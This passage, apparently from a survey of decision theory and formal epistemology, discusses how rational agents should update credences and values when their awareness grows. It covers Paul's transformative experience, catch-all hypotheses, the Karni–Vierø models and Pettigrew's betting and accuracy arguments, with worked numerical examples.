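Any two contexts share only two prizes, and the person ranks those in the same order in both, so R1 holds. But no single set of utilities fits all three contexts. The first two rows imply that a better dinner matters as much as a better holiday, while the third implies that it matters twice as much. Dietrich proves that this can't happen if all the contexts have at least two outcomes in common.

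It also can't happen to an agent whose awareness only grows. If an outcome is on her list at two different times, it must have been there at every time in between, because an outcome that has divided doesn't recombine. We can therefore scale each new utility function to match the previous one, and every outcome keeps its utility for as long as it remains on the list. The person with the raffle prizes, by contrast, forgets some prizes when thinking of others, so their awareness shifts back and forth. For awareness growth, the important difference from Karni and Vierø is that outcomes can divide.

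Dietrich also describes a stricter kind of agent, whom he calls classical. For this agent, the utility of a coarse outcome is the average utility of the detailed outcomes it contains, weighted by fixed probabilities. When the agent starts to distinguish easy thrillers from hard ones, the old utility of a thriller must therefore be the weighted average of the two new utilities, as in Bradley's rule. Dietrich suggests that Bolker's theorem, on which Bradley also builds, could help provide axioms for such an agent.

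But he questions whether a classical agent is plausible, since someone who can average over the details of an outcome would seem to have them in mind already. His best case is an agent who could have thought about the details but kept to a simpler picture, and he leaves open whether people think this way. Bradley's rule may therefore suit a filmgoer who has often struggled with foreign films better than someone who has never seen a foreign film.

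### Paul on choosing what one cannot imagine

The filmgoer didn't expect their values to change. But people sometimes know that an experience will show them something they can't yet imagine, and that this will affect how much they value the result. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally choose or decline such an experience based on what they think it would be like.

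Her main example is the decision to have a first child. Her standard of rationality is fairly undemanding. To meet it, you list the relevant outcomes, estimate their values and probabilities, and choose the act with the highest expected value. You can make mistakes, and rough values are enough.

Paul compares a prospective parent with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but not what it is like to see red. Paul argues that she therefore can't know whether seeing red would delight or terrify her, or how intense the feeling would be. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned otherwise. Having a child is often "personally transformative" as well, because it can replace your core preferences.

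You want to decide whether to have a child based on the value of what it would be like for you. Paul argues that you can't know what it would be like until you have one, so you can't assign it even an approximate value, and therefore can't calculate which option is better. You may guess correctly that you would love being a parent, but Paul thinks a lucky guess doesn't make the choice rational.

Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. Under the maximin rule, for instance, you choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so you have to be able to compare the outcomes. Paul considers someone who has never tasted the Australian spread Vegemite. Even if the possibilities are divided into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", this person doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be, and so can't give either possibility a value.

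In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply that new experiences resemble familiar ones enough to give us partial knowledge of what they are like. With that knowledge, we can often form credences about how desirable we would find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes another of their examples, a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it. You can rationally decide to look without knowing what the experience will be like.

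According to the encyclopedia, Paul answers that someone who looks in the box for this reason is not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She also thinks people should make such personal decisions using values they have assigned themselves, rather than other people's verdicts. This answer protects her conclusion but narrows it. The box example shows that you can have good evidence about an experience's value without knowing what it is like, and a prospective parent who relied on such evidence could meet the standard of rationality that Paul started with.

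### Steele and Stefánsson's reply

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that a prospective parent's ignorance is unusual, and interpret it as limited awareness. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness they didn't know existed, in which they can still function reasonably well. This is an expansion. They may also realise that their enjoyment of their child's company depends on how sociable the child is, which is a refinement. A prospective parent who expects to make discoveries like these anticipates awareness growth.

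Steele and Stefánsson argue for this interpretation mainly by elimination. Not knowing which of several possible experiences you will have is ordinary uncertainty, and even being unable to assign them precise probabilities doesn't seem extraordinary enough. Not knowing what the possibilities are is a better candidate. But Paul assumes that the prospective parent can divide the relevant possibilities finely enough and lacks only their values. They think the two descriptions are compatible, because an agent who anticipates awareness growth already has coarse outcomes whose details she can't fill in.

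They then argue that such an agent can still give those outcomes an expected value. Their principle, called Awareness Reflection for outcome values, tells her to defer to a future self who is more aware but has not changed in any way that would make her less enlightened. Let f(E) be the outcome of act f if event E occurs, and let V+ be a value function she might have after her awareness grows. The principle requires that

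V(f(E) | V+) = V+(f(E)).

The left-hand side is the value she gives the outcome now, on the supposition that V+ will be her future value function.

Suppose she is certain that her awareness will grow without any other personal change, and that her probabilities for the events will stay the same. She also doesn't mind which values she ends up with, and the outcome itself gives her no evidence about them. In this case it makes no difference whether we use Bradley's measure of conditional desirability or Joyce's. If V₁+, …, Vₙ+ are all the value functions she might have, Jeffrey's averaging formula and the principle together give

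V(f(E)) = P(V₁+) × V₁+(f(E)) + … + P(Vₙ+) × Vₙ+(f(E)).

For example, someone might have a credence of 0.6 that they would value parenthood at 10 once they knew what it was like, 0.3 that they would value it at −5, and 0.1 that they would value it at −20. They should now value parenthood at 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5. If they value remaining childless at 1, they should have a child.

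This person is certain that the value will change, since none of the three possible values is 2.5. Bradley's rule would require the value to stay at 2.5 whatever they discovered, whereas Awareness Reflection only requires the possible rises and falls to balance. Awareness Reflection also allows the filmgoer's change of mind. If the filmgoer had been sure that some discovery would lower the value of a thriller to 2.25, they should have valued it at 2.25 from the start. But they didn't predict this, so they did nothing wrong by valuing it at 4 and then changing their mind.

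*Beyond Uncertainty* defends a similar principle for preferences between acts by showing what can happen if you violate it. Suppose you want to go to the beach, but predict that you would prefer to stay at home if you became more aware. You should then be willing to pay to make staying at home impossible. This seems irrational, because you would be paying to act on less information. Binding yourself can be reasonable in other cases. A father who remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers might have a vasectomy in case he later wants another child, because he has a more vivid idea now of what caring for a small child is like than he will have later.

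### What a planner can predict about future values

To use the averaging formula, a prospective parent needs credences about their own future values. Steele and Stefánsson suggest asking how someone with the same preferences and beliefs, but more awareness, would judge the outcome. Observing similar people who already have children can help, as can past decisions of the same type. Someone might have found, for example, that career changes bring surprises that are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. But Steele and Stefánsson concede that the principle may rarely apply, since the agent must have the relevant future values in mind.

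Personal transformation raises the further problem of whether to defer to your future self. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you have good reason to do so if you expect to become more enlightened, but not if you expect to become an entirely different person. You can therefore base your current values on the futures in which your awareness grows in an enlightening way, as long as you have some confidence that it will.

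That requires you to tell enlightenment from corruption in advance. In a story of Derek Parfit's that the encyclopedia retells, a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. When he is rich, he may say that experience has taught him what wealth is really like, while his younger self would say that wealth had corrupted him. Steele and Stefánsson's principle doesn't determine which of them is right. Parenthood raises the same problem, because people rarely find out what having a child is like without also being changed by the child.

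The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight, so that the young Russian would not have to accept or reject his older self's values completely. Paul objects that this treats our future selves like other people.

Pettigrew's proposal and Awareness Reflection both require present and future values to be on a common scale. The filmgoer had such a scale, because a euro was worth the same to them before and after they thought about language. But a new parent may come to care differently about money, sleep and work all at once. Without something whose value stays the same, it is unclear what would make it true that the parent will value having a child at 10 rather than 5 on the old scale.

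## Allowing for possibilities one cannot yet describe

Someone about to take a newly approved medicine may suspect that it has effects nobody has thought of. Unlike a prospective parent, who can name the outcome whose value is in doubt, this person cannot name the effects they suspect. The simplest way to represent this suspicion is to give the agent a credence in a catch-all ("something I have not thought of").

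De Canson gives the example of someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories. Coming to think of short stories is an expansion if they had no catch-all, but if they already had a credence in "something else", the new thought divides that credence.

| | Novel | Poems | Short stories | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
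| **Without a catch-all, before** | 0.625 | 0.375 | none | none |
| **Without a catch-all, after** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |
| **With a catch-all, before** | 0.5 | 0.3 | none | 0.2 |
| **With a catch-all, after** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The odds on a novel against poems stay at 5:3 throughout, but only the agent with a catch-all keeps both credences unchanged. With a catch-all, any expansion becomes a refinement, because "something else" already included the new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson call this approach far more elegant than their own, though they reject it.

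### Can anyone have a credence in a catch-all?

They doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the agent who is supposed to have it. "Something else" means the full set of possibilities minus those the agent has thought of. To understand it, she would presumably need some grasp of the full set, but by assumption she can't articulate some of its members.

Philosophers of science have worried more about the catch-all's probability. Evidence supports a theory if the theory makes that evidence likely, but nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if the true theory were one that no one has formulated. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and Bradley asks on what basis we could assign a probability to prospects we know nothing about.

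According to de Canson, this confuses not knowing a proposition's content with knowing nothing about it. If the person who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Henri Poincaré described the history of science as "the wreckage of one theory piled on the rubble of another". A physicist who takes that history seriously may be fairly confident that the true theory is one nobody has thought of. The conservationist could reason the same way from the record of other imported predators.

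Ordinary propositions can be just as obscure. Suppose a physicist tells a layperson that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity. The layperson understands neither any better than "something else". If Bayesians had to give up every proposition whose probability is hard to estimate, they would lose much of what they want to model.

This reply seems right, but a reason to expect something else does not justify giving it a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4. De Canson suggests that imprecise probabilities may help. She finds it curious that some critics of catch-alls, including Bradley, recommend imprecise probabilities for other kinds of severe uncertainty.

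### Wenmackers and Romeijn on new scientific theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn include a catch-all among a scientist's hypotheses but do not give it a definite probability. According to de Canson, they let the scientist either leave the probability indefinite, or give the catch-all no probability at all and make every judgement conditional on one of the formulated theories being true.

Scientists can still compare the theories they have. Let τ be the unknown credence in the catch-all, and let theories A and B share the remaining 1 − τ in the proportions a and b. After evidence E, the odds between them are

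(1 − τ) × a × P(E | A) to (1 − τ) × b × P(E | B).

The factor 1 − τ cancels, and the probability of E given the catch-all doesn't appear. If A was three times as likely as B, and E is three times as likely under B as under A, the two theories are now equally likely. The probability of A itself remains unknown, because it depends on τ and on how likely E is if neither theory is true.

When someone formulates a third theory, it moves out of the catch-all and joins A and B. Wenmackers and Romeijn require the new probabilities to preserve the old proportions on the part of the algebra that already existed, so the odds between A and B stay the same. If the new theory gets probability 0.2 among the three, A and B each fall from 0.5 to 0.4, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

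This works well for choosing between theories. It is less useful to an engineer or a patient, who may need to know how likely it is that all the current theories are wrong. As de Canson points out, the version with no probability for the catch-all is also very close to leaving it out.

### De Canson's argument for refinement

De Canson goes further than defending catch-alls against objections. She argues that orthodox Bayesians are already committed to them, and therefore to treating all awareness growth as refinement. We can set out the argument in six steps:

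1. A rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so they are defined on an algebra. An agent with a credence in a proposition therefore also has one in its negation.
2. The tautology of the algebra represents what is necessarily true, and not merely whatever covers the possibilities the agent has in mind. (The necessity may be logical or metaphysical, or a matter of what we can determine without experience.)
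3. "The book is a novel or poems" is not necessarily true.
4. So the agent has a credence in "the book is neither a novel nor poems", which is not a contradiction. This is a catch-all.
5. What is necessarily true doesn't change when someone has a new idea, so the tautology covers the same possibilities before and after.
6. Any new possibility must therefore be part of something in which the agent already had a credence.

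On this view, the agent needs the catch-all now, whether or not she ever discovers a new possibility. It has no special status, since "something else" enters the algebra in the same way as "it will not rain". An algebra represents only the logical relations between propositions, so an orthodox Bayesian cannot express the difference between an expansion and a refinement. De Canson describes awareness growth as becoming more discerning. For example, the recipient of the book used to lump all other genres together and can now distinguish one of them from the rest.

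Steele and Stefánsson answered an earlier manuscript of her paper. They concede that their doubts about whether catch-alls make sense may prove too much, because abstractness comes in degrees and people have credences in many things they can't spell out. But this shows only that an agent may have a catch-all, not that rationality requires one. Even if it does, they would rather not build a disputed norm into a model meant to help us assess that norm.

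Their answer amounts to rejecting step 2, since the tautology in their model covers only the possibilities the agent recognises. De Canson successfully argues that awareness growth gives people who already accept step 2 no reason to abandon it, but she doesn't try to persuade those who reject it.

The refinement view has more trouble with an agent who is convinced that every book is a novel or a collection of poems. This agent takes a contingent proposition to be necessary and has no catch-all to divide. De Canson treats the mistake as an instance of the old problem of logical omniscience, which is that Bayesian theory requires agents to recognise every necessary truth and logical relation. She also says that the examples in the literature are not of this kind. But Steele and Stefánsson describe the filmgoer who discovers dramas as having previously thought that thrillers and comedies covered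 every case. If we take that description literally, the refinement view implies that the filmgoer was irrational at the start, and it cannot represent the discovery.

The view also makes conservative rules more demanding, because Awareness Rigidity lets old odds change after an expansion but not after a refinement. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in "some theory other than Newton's", and thinks such a theory is as likely as not to make the measured speed of light constant. The physicist's credence in unknown theories with a constant speed is then 0.1. Special relativity is one of these theories, so Awareness Rigidity caps its credence at 0.1, however convincing it looks once someone explains it. A defender of the rule would have to attribute any credence above 0.1 to a separate inference.

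### What the unknown is worth

A credence in the catch-all is not enough for making decisions. A patient who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an unknown side effect also needs some idea of how bad it would be.

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to agents who expect surprises. They add an abstract consequence, x, to the list of known ones. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one consequence, many, or none. As before, a state specifies a consequence for every act. In their example, a patient can take an old medicine or a new one, and each can succeed or fail. Adding x gives 3² = 9 states instead of four. In this table, which uses invented numbers, the patient is sure that the old medicine can only succeed or fail.

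| | New: success | New: failure | New: something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: success** | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| **Old: failure** | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Old: something unknown** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Karni and Vierø infer utilities from choices among bets, so someone must be able to settle each bet. Nobody can pay out x in a state where both medicines have familiar results, because no unknown consequence has turned up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets to pay x only in the other five states, where the payoff can be "whatever new consequence we discover".

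Karni and Vierø's first six axioms are close to those of ordinary expected utility theory. They yield a unique probability for each of the nine states and a utility for each known consequence, but not a single utility for x, because its value might still depend on what the bet would have paid in the four familiar states. In the ordinary theory, the independence axiom rules out such dependence, but here it can't, because x is not a possible prize in the familiar states. Karni and Vierø therefore add an axiom called separability, which requires the agent's preference between prizes in the surprising states to stay the same whatever the bet pays in the familiar ones.

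With this axiom, the agent maximises expected utility and x has its own utility. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose the patient is indifferent between getting a failure in the surprising states and getting a gamble there with a ¾ chance of success and a ¼ chance of x. Then ¾ × 1 + ¼ × u(x) = 0, so u(x) = −3. The old medicine is worth 0.6, and the new one is worth 0.75 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.45. A less fearful patient, with u(x) = −1, would value the new medicine at 0.65 and take it.

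Karni and Vierø's earlier model includes only the four familiar states. With the same odds among them, the new medicine has a 5/6 chance of success against 0.6 for the old one, so everyone should take the new one. This difference provides a test. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one. If only the familiar states counted, the bets would have the same results as the medicines, and these choices would conflict. They make sense if the patient allows for a possibility that neither bet covers.

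Karni and Vierø interpret u(x) as an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. It is a single number, the same whichever act leads to the surprise. A person may reasonably dread the unknown effects of a medicine and look forward to those of living abroad, but a model that included both choices could represent this difference only through the probabilities of the unknown effects.

### Whether a discovery leaves less to discover

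Suppose doctors find that the new medicine can cause an unfamiliar kind of numbness. With three known consequences and a new "none of the above", there are now 4² = 16 states. The four familiar states do not change, but each state that contained x divides. For example, "the old medicine succeeds and the new one does something unknown" becomes one state with numbness and one with something still unknown.

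Karni and Vierø split their consistency axiom in two. Under the first part, the discovery doesn't change preferences between bets that differ only in the familiar states. Under the second, it doesn't change preferences between bets that differ only in the states that contained x, provided the bets don't depend on how those states divide. Reverse Bayesianism then holds within each group separately. The 0.45 and 0.30 in the table must keep their ratio of 3:2, and so must the 0.06 and 0.04, with each state's probability now summed over the parts into which it has divided. But the axioms don't determine how much probability moves between the groups.

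This freedom allows a discovery to change the sense of ignorance, which is the total probability of the states in which something is still unknown. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. The discovery of the structure of DNA, by contrast, answered some questions but also showed scientists how much else they did not know. If someone was indifferent between a bet on a surprise and a 10 percent chance of the same prize before a discovery, and prefers the bet afterward, their sense of ignorance has grown.

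| | Familiar states | States with numbness and nothing unknown | States with something still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.90 | none | 0.10 |
| **After, with less left to discover** | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **After, with as much left** | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| **After, with more left** | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

If the sense of ignorance stays the same or grows, the familiar states must all lose probability by the same proportion. If it shrinks, they may gain or lose probability.

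Only the second row satisfies Awareness Rigidity when the agent has a catch-all. The rule keeps the total probability of the old "something unknown" at 0.10, so any probability assigned to numbness leaves less for what is still unknown. An agent who combines a catch-all with Awareness Rigidity can therefore never expect more surprises than before just because of a new idea. That seems too strict, given how often one discovery has led to others.

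### Surprises over time

Someone who expects one discovery may expect others to follow. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, represents this as a tree of possible histories, which has more branches at each step after the agent learns of a new consequence. With two acts and one known consequence, there are four possible histories after one period. The one without discoveries leads to four branches, the two with one discovery lead to nine each, and the one with two discoveries leads to sixteen. So there are 4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38 histories after two periods, and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with four branches at each step would have 16 and 64.

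Vierø adds two axioms about the unknown. The agent must treat all consequences that she can't yet describe as equally good, whenever she might discover them, and her attitude to the unknown must never change. Together with seven axioms that are more familiar, these imply that the agent always maximises discounted expected utility. Known consequences keep their utilities, newly discovered ones can receive any utility, and whatever is still unknown keeps the same value. The agent can plan ahead by estimating her future utility function, using that value for everything she has yet to discover. She may abandon the plan when she learns of something new, but will still think it was right given what she knew when she made it.

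In a simple market with one asset, growing awareness makes both prices and expectations about future prices more volatile. For example, the asset might be a factory that makes plastic for water bottles. Its owner may discover that a new technology needs the same plastic, or that the plastic is toxic, and either discovery would change what the owner expects from then on.

Vierø suggests that the most controversial axiom may be the one requiring a constant attitude to the unknown. It prevents an agent who has had one nasty surprise from expecting the next to be nasty too. Vierø defends it on the grounds that the agent knows nothing about how good or bad unknown consequences tend to be, and so may as well keep the same outlook. This is plausible for the first surprise but not for the tenth, because by then the agent has earlier surprises to learn from.

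The axiom also conflicts with Bradley's rule for desires. Suppose the patient values "something unknown" at −3, then realises it might be numbness, which is worth only −0.5. The patient thinks numbness is four times as likely as anything else it might be. Under Vierø's axiom, whatever is still unknown stays at −3, so the old catch-all is now worth 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1. Bradley's rule would keep the old catch-all at −3, so the value of what is still unknown would have to fall to −13. It would be odd for the patient to become so much more afraid of the remaining unknowns after learning that the most likely surprise is mild.

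### Hammond's growing decision trees

Hundreds of histories after three periods are already too many for a real decision, and Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doubts that anyone could list all the possibilities even in principle. Hammond starts instead from whatever tree of choices and events the agent can draw. The agent then "enlivens" the tree by marking the branches where something it leaves out might happen. At a marked point, events either continue as drawn or follow a new branch.

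The agent can't describe what lies along the new branch, so she cuts it off and writes down a single number, her estimate of how well things would go from there. Let η be her probability that events leave the original tree, v the value of continuing as drawn, and γ her estimate for the new branch. The marked point is then worth

(1 − η) × v + η × γ.

Before the conservationist thought of the native plants, she valued releasing the moth at 0.9 and uprooting the cactus at 0.4. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to the release going wrong in some way she can't foresee, and values that outcome at −5. The release is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.31, so she should uproot the cactus. If she valued the unforeseen outcome at −4 instead, the release would be worth 0.41 and would still be slightly better than uprooting the cactus.

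Hammond had shown earlier that, under certain conditions, rational choice in any finite decision tree means maximising expected utility. The main condition is that the results an agent can end up with depend only on which results are available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices. The new paper's main result extends this conclusion to enlivened trees with missing branches, if the agent treats the estimates as utilities. Reverse Bayesianism also holds, in the sense that the agent's probabilities conditional on events staying within the original tree are the ones she started with.

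Unlike Karni and Vierø's u(x), the estimate can differ from branch to branch, so the agent can fear one kind of surprise and welcome another. But the theorem requires only that she have an estimate, and Hammond accepts that full rationality would also require her to justify it. In chess, simulation can provide a justification. A program that can't follow every line of play to the end can stop after a few moves and estimate the value of that position by playing out many random games from it. The conservationist has no such simulation of what might follow the release of a moth.

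### Giving the unknown some content

Past surprises can at least help an agent judge the probability of meeting something new. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) considers an agent who meets one object after another without knowing in advance what kinds there are, like a biologist collecting species. She can't have a credence in meeting a particular unknown species, but if she labels species by when they first appeared, she can have a credence that tomorrow's species will be new, or that it will be the one she first met on the third day.

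If the agent collects in the same way every day, the order of her finds should not matter. Over three days, the sequences "same, same, different", "same, different, same" and "different, same, same" should be equally likely. Suppose also that the probability of a new kind depends only on how many kinds she has met and how many objects she has sampled, and that the probability of a known kind depends only on how often she has met it and on the number of objects. Statisticians had shown that her predictions must then follow a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After T objects of k different kinds,

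P(the next is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ), and P(the next is of kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ),

where nⱼ is the number of objects of kind j so far, α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Schipper shows which preferences among bets correspond to this rule, so that we can in principle work out α and θ from an agent's choices.

Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, under which the probability of something new after ten objects is 1/11, however many kinds have turned up. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, it is 3/11 if the ten objects were of four kinds and 5/11 if they were of eight. The general rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, because finding a new kind changes the probabilities of the old kinds only through their shared denominator, T + θ. Schipper notes that some other rules that ignore the order of the finds do not satisfy it.

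Under this formula, a discovery should also sometimes make an agent expect more discoveries. Meeting a new kind adds α to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the probability of another new kind rises if it was below α and falls if it was above. With α = 0.5, the probability for the agent who had met four kinds rises from 3/11, or about 0.27, to 3.5/12, or about 0.29. For De Morgan's agent, the probability of another new kind always falls after a discovery.

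The shadow propositions in Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* let an agent have beliefs about how many propositions she is missing, whereas a catch-all puts everything unknown into one proposition. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that she has overlooked nothing, and thinks that otherwise she has overlooked five propositions. If she then becomes aware of one new proposition, she can rule out the states with no shadow propositions, so she becomes certain that four more remain.

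Her credence that something is still unknown has risen from 0.1 to 1, although she has ruled out only states that her discovery contradicts. A defender of Awareness Rigidity can use this to explain a growing sense of ignorance. The new idea divides the catch-all, and her having missed it is evidence about how much else she has missed.

Schipper's rule needs a long series of similar trials, which a biologist may have but a conservationist releasing one moth does not. Shadow propositions can be used without such a series, but the agent has to supply the 90 percent and the five herself. A count of past surprises helps in estimating the value of the next one only if someone has also recorded how good or bad they were.

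## Arguments from betting and accuracy, and experiments with people

Bayesians defend conditionalisation with examples and axioms about choice. They also argue that an agent who departs from it can lose money for certain, or should expect to make worse decisions or hold less accurate beliefs. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies six such arguments to awareness growth and finds that they support three different norms. Economists have also studied in the laboratory whether people in fact keep their old odds when their awareness grows.

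### Why conditionalise?

In Pettigrew's example, you are wondering about your friend Jan's politics. Your credences are 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. If you learn that she is not a conservative, conditionalisation gives you credences of 3/5 in "liberal" and 2/5 in "centrist". Suppose you plan to adopt 1/2 in each instead.

David Lewis showed that a bookmaker who knows such a plan can take money from you whatever the truth is. The argument assumes that you will buy or sell a bet at its expected value. With some invented stakes, it works like this:

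1. Today the bookmaker sells you a bet that pays £12 if Jan is a liberal and refunds your money if she is a conservative. You pay £7.20, since 3/12 × 12 + 7/12 × 7.20 = 7.20.
2. She also sells you, for 50p, a bet that pays £1.20 if Jan is not a conservative.
3. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for £6, which is now your price for it.

If Jan is a conservative, you get your £7.20 back and lose 50p. If she isn't, you lose £1.20 on the first bet and make 70p on the second, so you lose 50p again. If you had planned to conditionalise, you would have asked £7.20 for the first bet, and the bookmaker could not have guaranteed herself a profit.

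Pettigrew divides Lewis's argument into two requirements. The first is that you should plan to be certain of whatever you learn. The second, which he calls the Weak Reflection Principle, is that your present credences should be a weighted average of the credences your plan might lead you to. Your plan for Jan violates the second requirement. The average for "conservative" matches your present credence of 7/12 only if the two possible results of your plan have weights of 5/12 and 7/12. With those weights, the average for "liberal" is 5/24, but your present credence in it is 6/24.

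Peter Brown's 1976 argument concerns expected utility. Suppose that after you learn that Jan is not a conservative, someone will offer you, for £6.60, a bet that pays £12 if she is a liberal. If you conditionalise, your credence that she is a liberal will be 3/5 and you will accept. If you plan to adopt a credence of 1/2 instead, you will decline. By your present credences, planning to accept has an expected value of 3/12 × 5.40 − 2/12 × 6.60 = £0.25, which you lose by planning to decline. Brown proved that, by your present credences, conditionalising does best in every decision you might face, and any other plan does worse in at least one.

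Hilary Greaves and David Wallace replaced utility with accuracy. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. If your credence is p, you expect a credence of q to have an inaccuracy of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. Measures on which every set of coherent credences expects to do better than any alternative are called strictly proper, and the argument works for all of them. Given that Jan is not a conservative, you expect a credence of 3/5 in "liberal" to have an inaccuracy of 0.24, and a credence of 1/2 to have one of 0.25.

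R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew gave Lewis's argument an accuracy version, which Michael Nielsen later corrected. If your present credences aren't an average of the ones you might move to, some other combination of present and later credences is more accurate in total, whatever the truth is.

These four arguments are about plans. They support a conclusion about your actual credences only with the further premise that you should carry out a plan unless you get a reason to abandon it. Dmitri Gallow avoids this premise. On his account, once you learn that Jan is not a conservative, you stop caring how accurate your credences would be if she were one. You then adopt the credences with the highest expected accuracy in the remaining cases, calculated using your old credences. These are the credences you get by conditionalising. Pettigrew's sixth argument is the same as Gallow's, except that it replaces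 the accuracy of credences with their usefulness for making decisions.

### Three norms for awareness growth

Pettigrew suggests two ways to make sense of planning for an idea you haven't had yet. We could treat a plan as a disposition, which an agent can have without thinking about it. Or we could treat a plan as a test, and count a change in credences as rational if it fits some plan the agent could rationally have adopted.

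Pettigrew thinks Brown's argument then faces a problem it cannot overcome. To calculate a plan's expected utility, we need to know what the plan would lead you to believe in each possible case. If Jan is a centrist, you will learn that she is not a conservative, but this doesn't determine which new political categories you will think of. The plan's expected utility and expected accuracy are therefore undefined. As a result, the arguments by Brown and by Greaves and Wallace impose no constraint, which Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

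We could fill the gap by adding credences about how your awareness might grow, as long as they were consistent with your existing ones. Both arguments would then require you to keep your old credence in every old proposition. But Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that only credences that agree with your old ones should be used to evaluate the new ones.

The arguments by Lewis and by Briggs and Pettigrew support the Weak Reflection Principle, but this norm permits very strange plans. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that she is on the right. You might come to divide the left into socialists and communists, or the right into social and fiscal conservatives.

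| | Jan is on the left | Jan is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **If you divide the left** | 3/12 + 2/12 = 5/12 | 7/12 |
| **If you divide the right** | 7/12 | 2/12 + 3/12 = 5/12 |

Under this plan you slightly lower your credence in whichever side you divide, for no reason. The two changes average out to your present credences, so the principle allows the plan. Pettigrew calls the principle "slightly toothless". If we treat plans only as a test, the principle rules out nothing, because we can always imagine another way for your awareness to grow that would have balanced the change you made.

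Gallow's argument has different results for refinement and expansion. If you realise that liberals may be either classical liberals or ordoliberals (a German school), you can still use your old credences to calculate the expected accuracy of any new credences in "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". The old credences have the highest expected accuracy, so you should keep them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism, and it is more specific than Bradley's principle of the same name. But if you realise that Jan might be a leftist, a category outside the three you had considered, your old credences no longer cover every case. You then can't use them to calculate expected accuracy, and the argument supports nothing stronger than Anything Goes.

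| Argument | Refinement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility or accuracy of a plan (Brown; Greaves and Wallace)** | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| **Sure loss or sure inaccuracy (Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew)** | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| **Expected accuracy or utility of new credences (Gallow and its practical version)** | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

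For refinements, whether they divide every possibility or only some, Conservatism is equivalent to Awareness Rigidity, so Gallow's argument is the closest thing here to an independent defence of Bradley's rule. Pettigrew thinks the argument rules out reasonable changes in credence. If you began with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three categories because you knew nothing about Jan, he thinks you could reasonably move to 1/4 in each of the four. Your credence in "liberal" would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which also violates reverse Bayesianism.

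This example is less persuasive than the one about the cinema owner. Someone who divides their credence equally among the categories they have in mind would become less confident that Jan is a liberal if they next learned that there are three kinds of conservative. A defender of the rule could say that the new categories only subdivide an old one, and so give no reason for a change. Pettigrew replies that in politics the level at which a category appears is often a result of political manoeuvring, and is no guide to how many people belong to it. That is a fair reason to distrust the old three-way division, but it applies equally to the new four-way one.

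A defender could also extend Gallow's argument to expansions by applying it only on the assumption that Jan isn't a leftist. You can't use your old credences to estimate how likely she is to be one, but you can use them to calculate the expected accuracy of your new credences on that assumption. The old credences again come out as the most accurate in expectation, which gives Awareness Rigidity. This works only if you still trust your old credences on that assumption, and Pettigrew's main conclusion is that you may not.

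### Bets on a list that turns out to be incomplete

Suppose your credences that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative are 1/3 each. You would pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she is a liberal, and the same for similar bets on the other two. If those are the only possibilities, you pay £3 and get £3 back. Now it occurs to you that she might be a leftist. The three bets together don't guarantee a loss, because you still break even if she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. But you lose £3 if she is a leftist, and you can't make a profit in any case. Pettigrew regards a possible loss with no possible gain as a weaker sign of irrationality than a sure loss, but still as a flaw that should prompt you to replace your credences.

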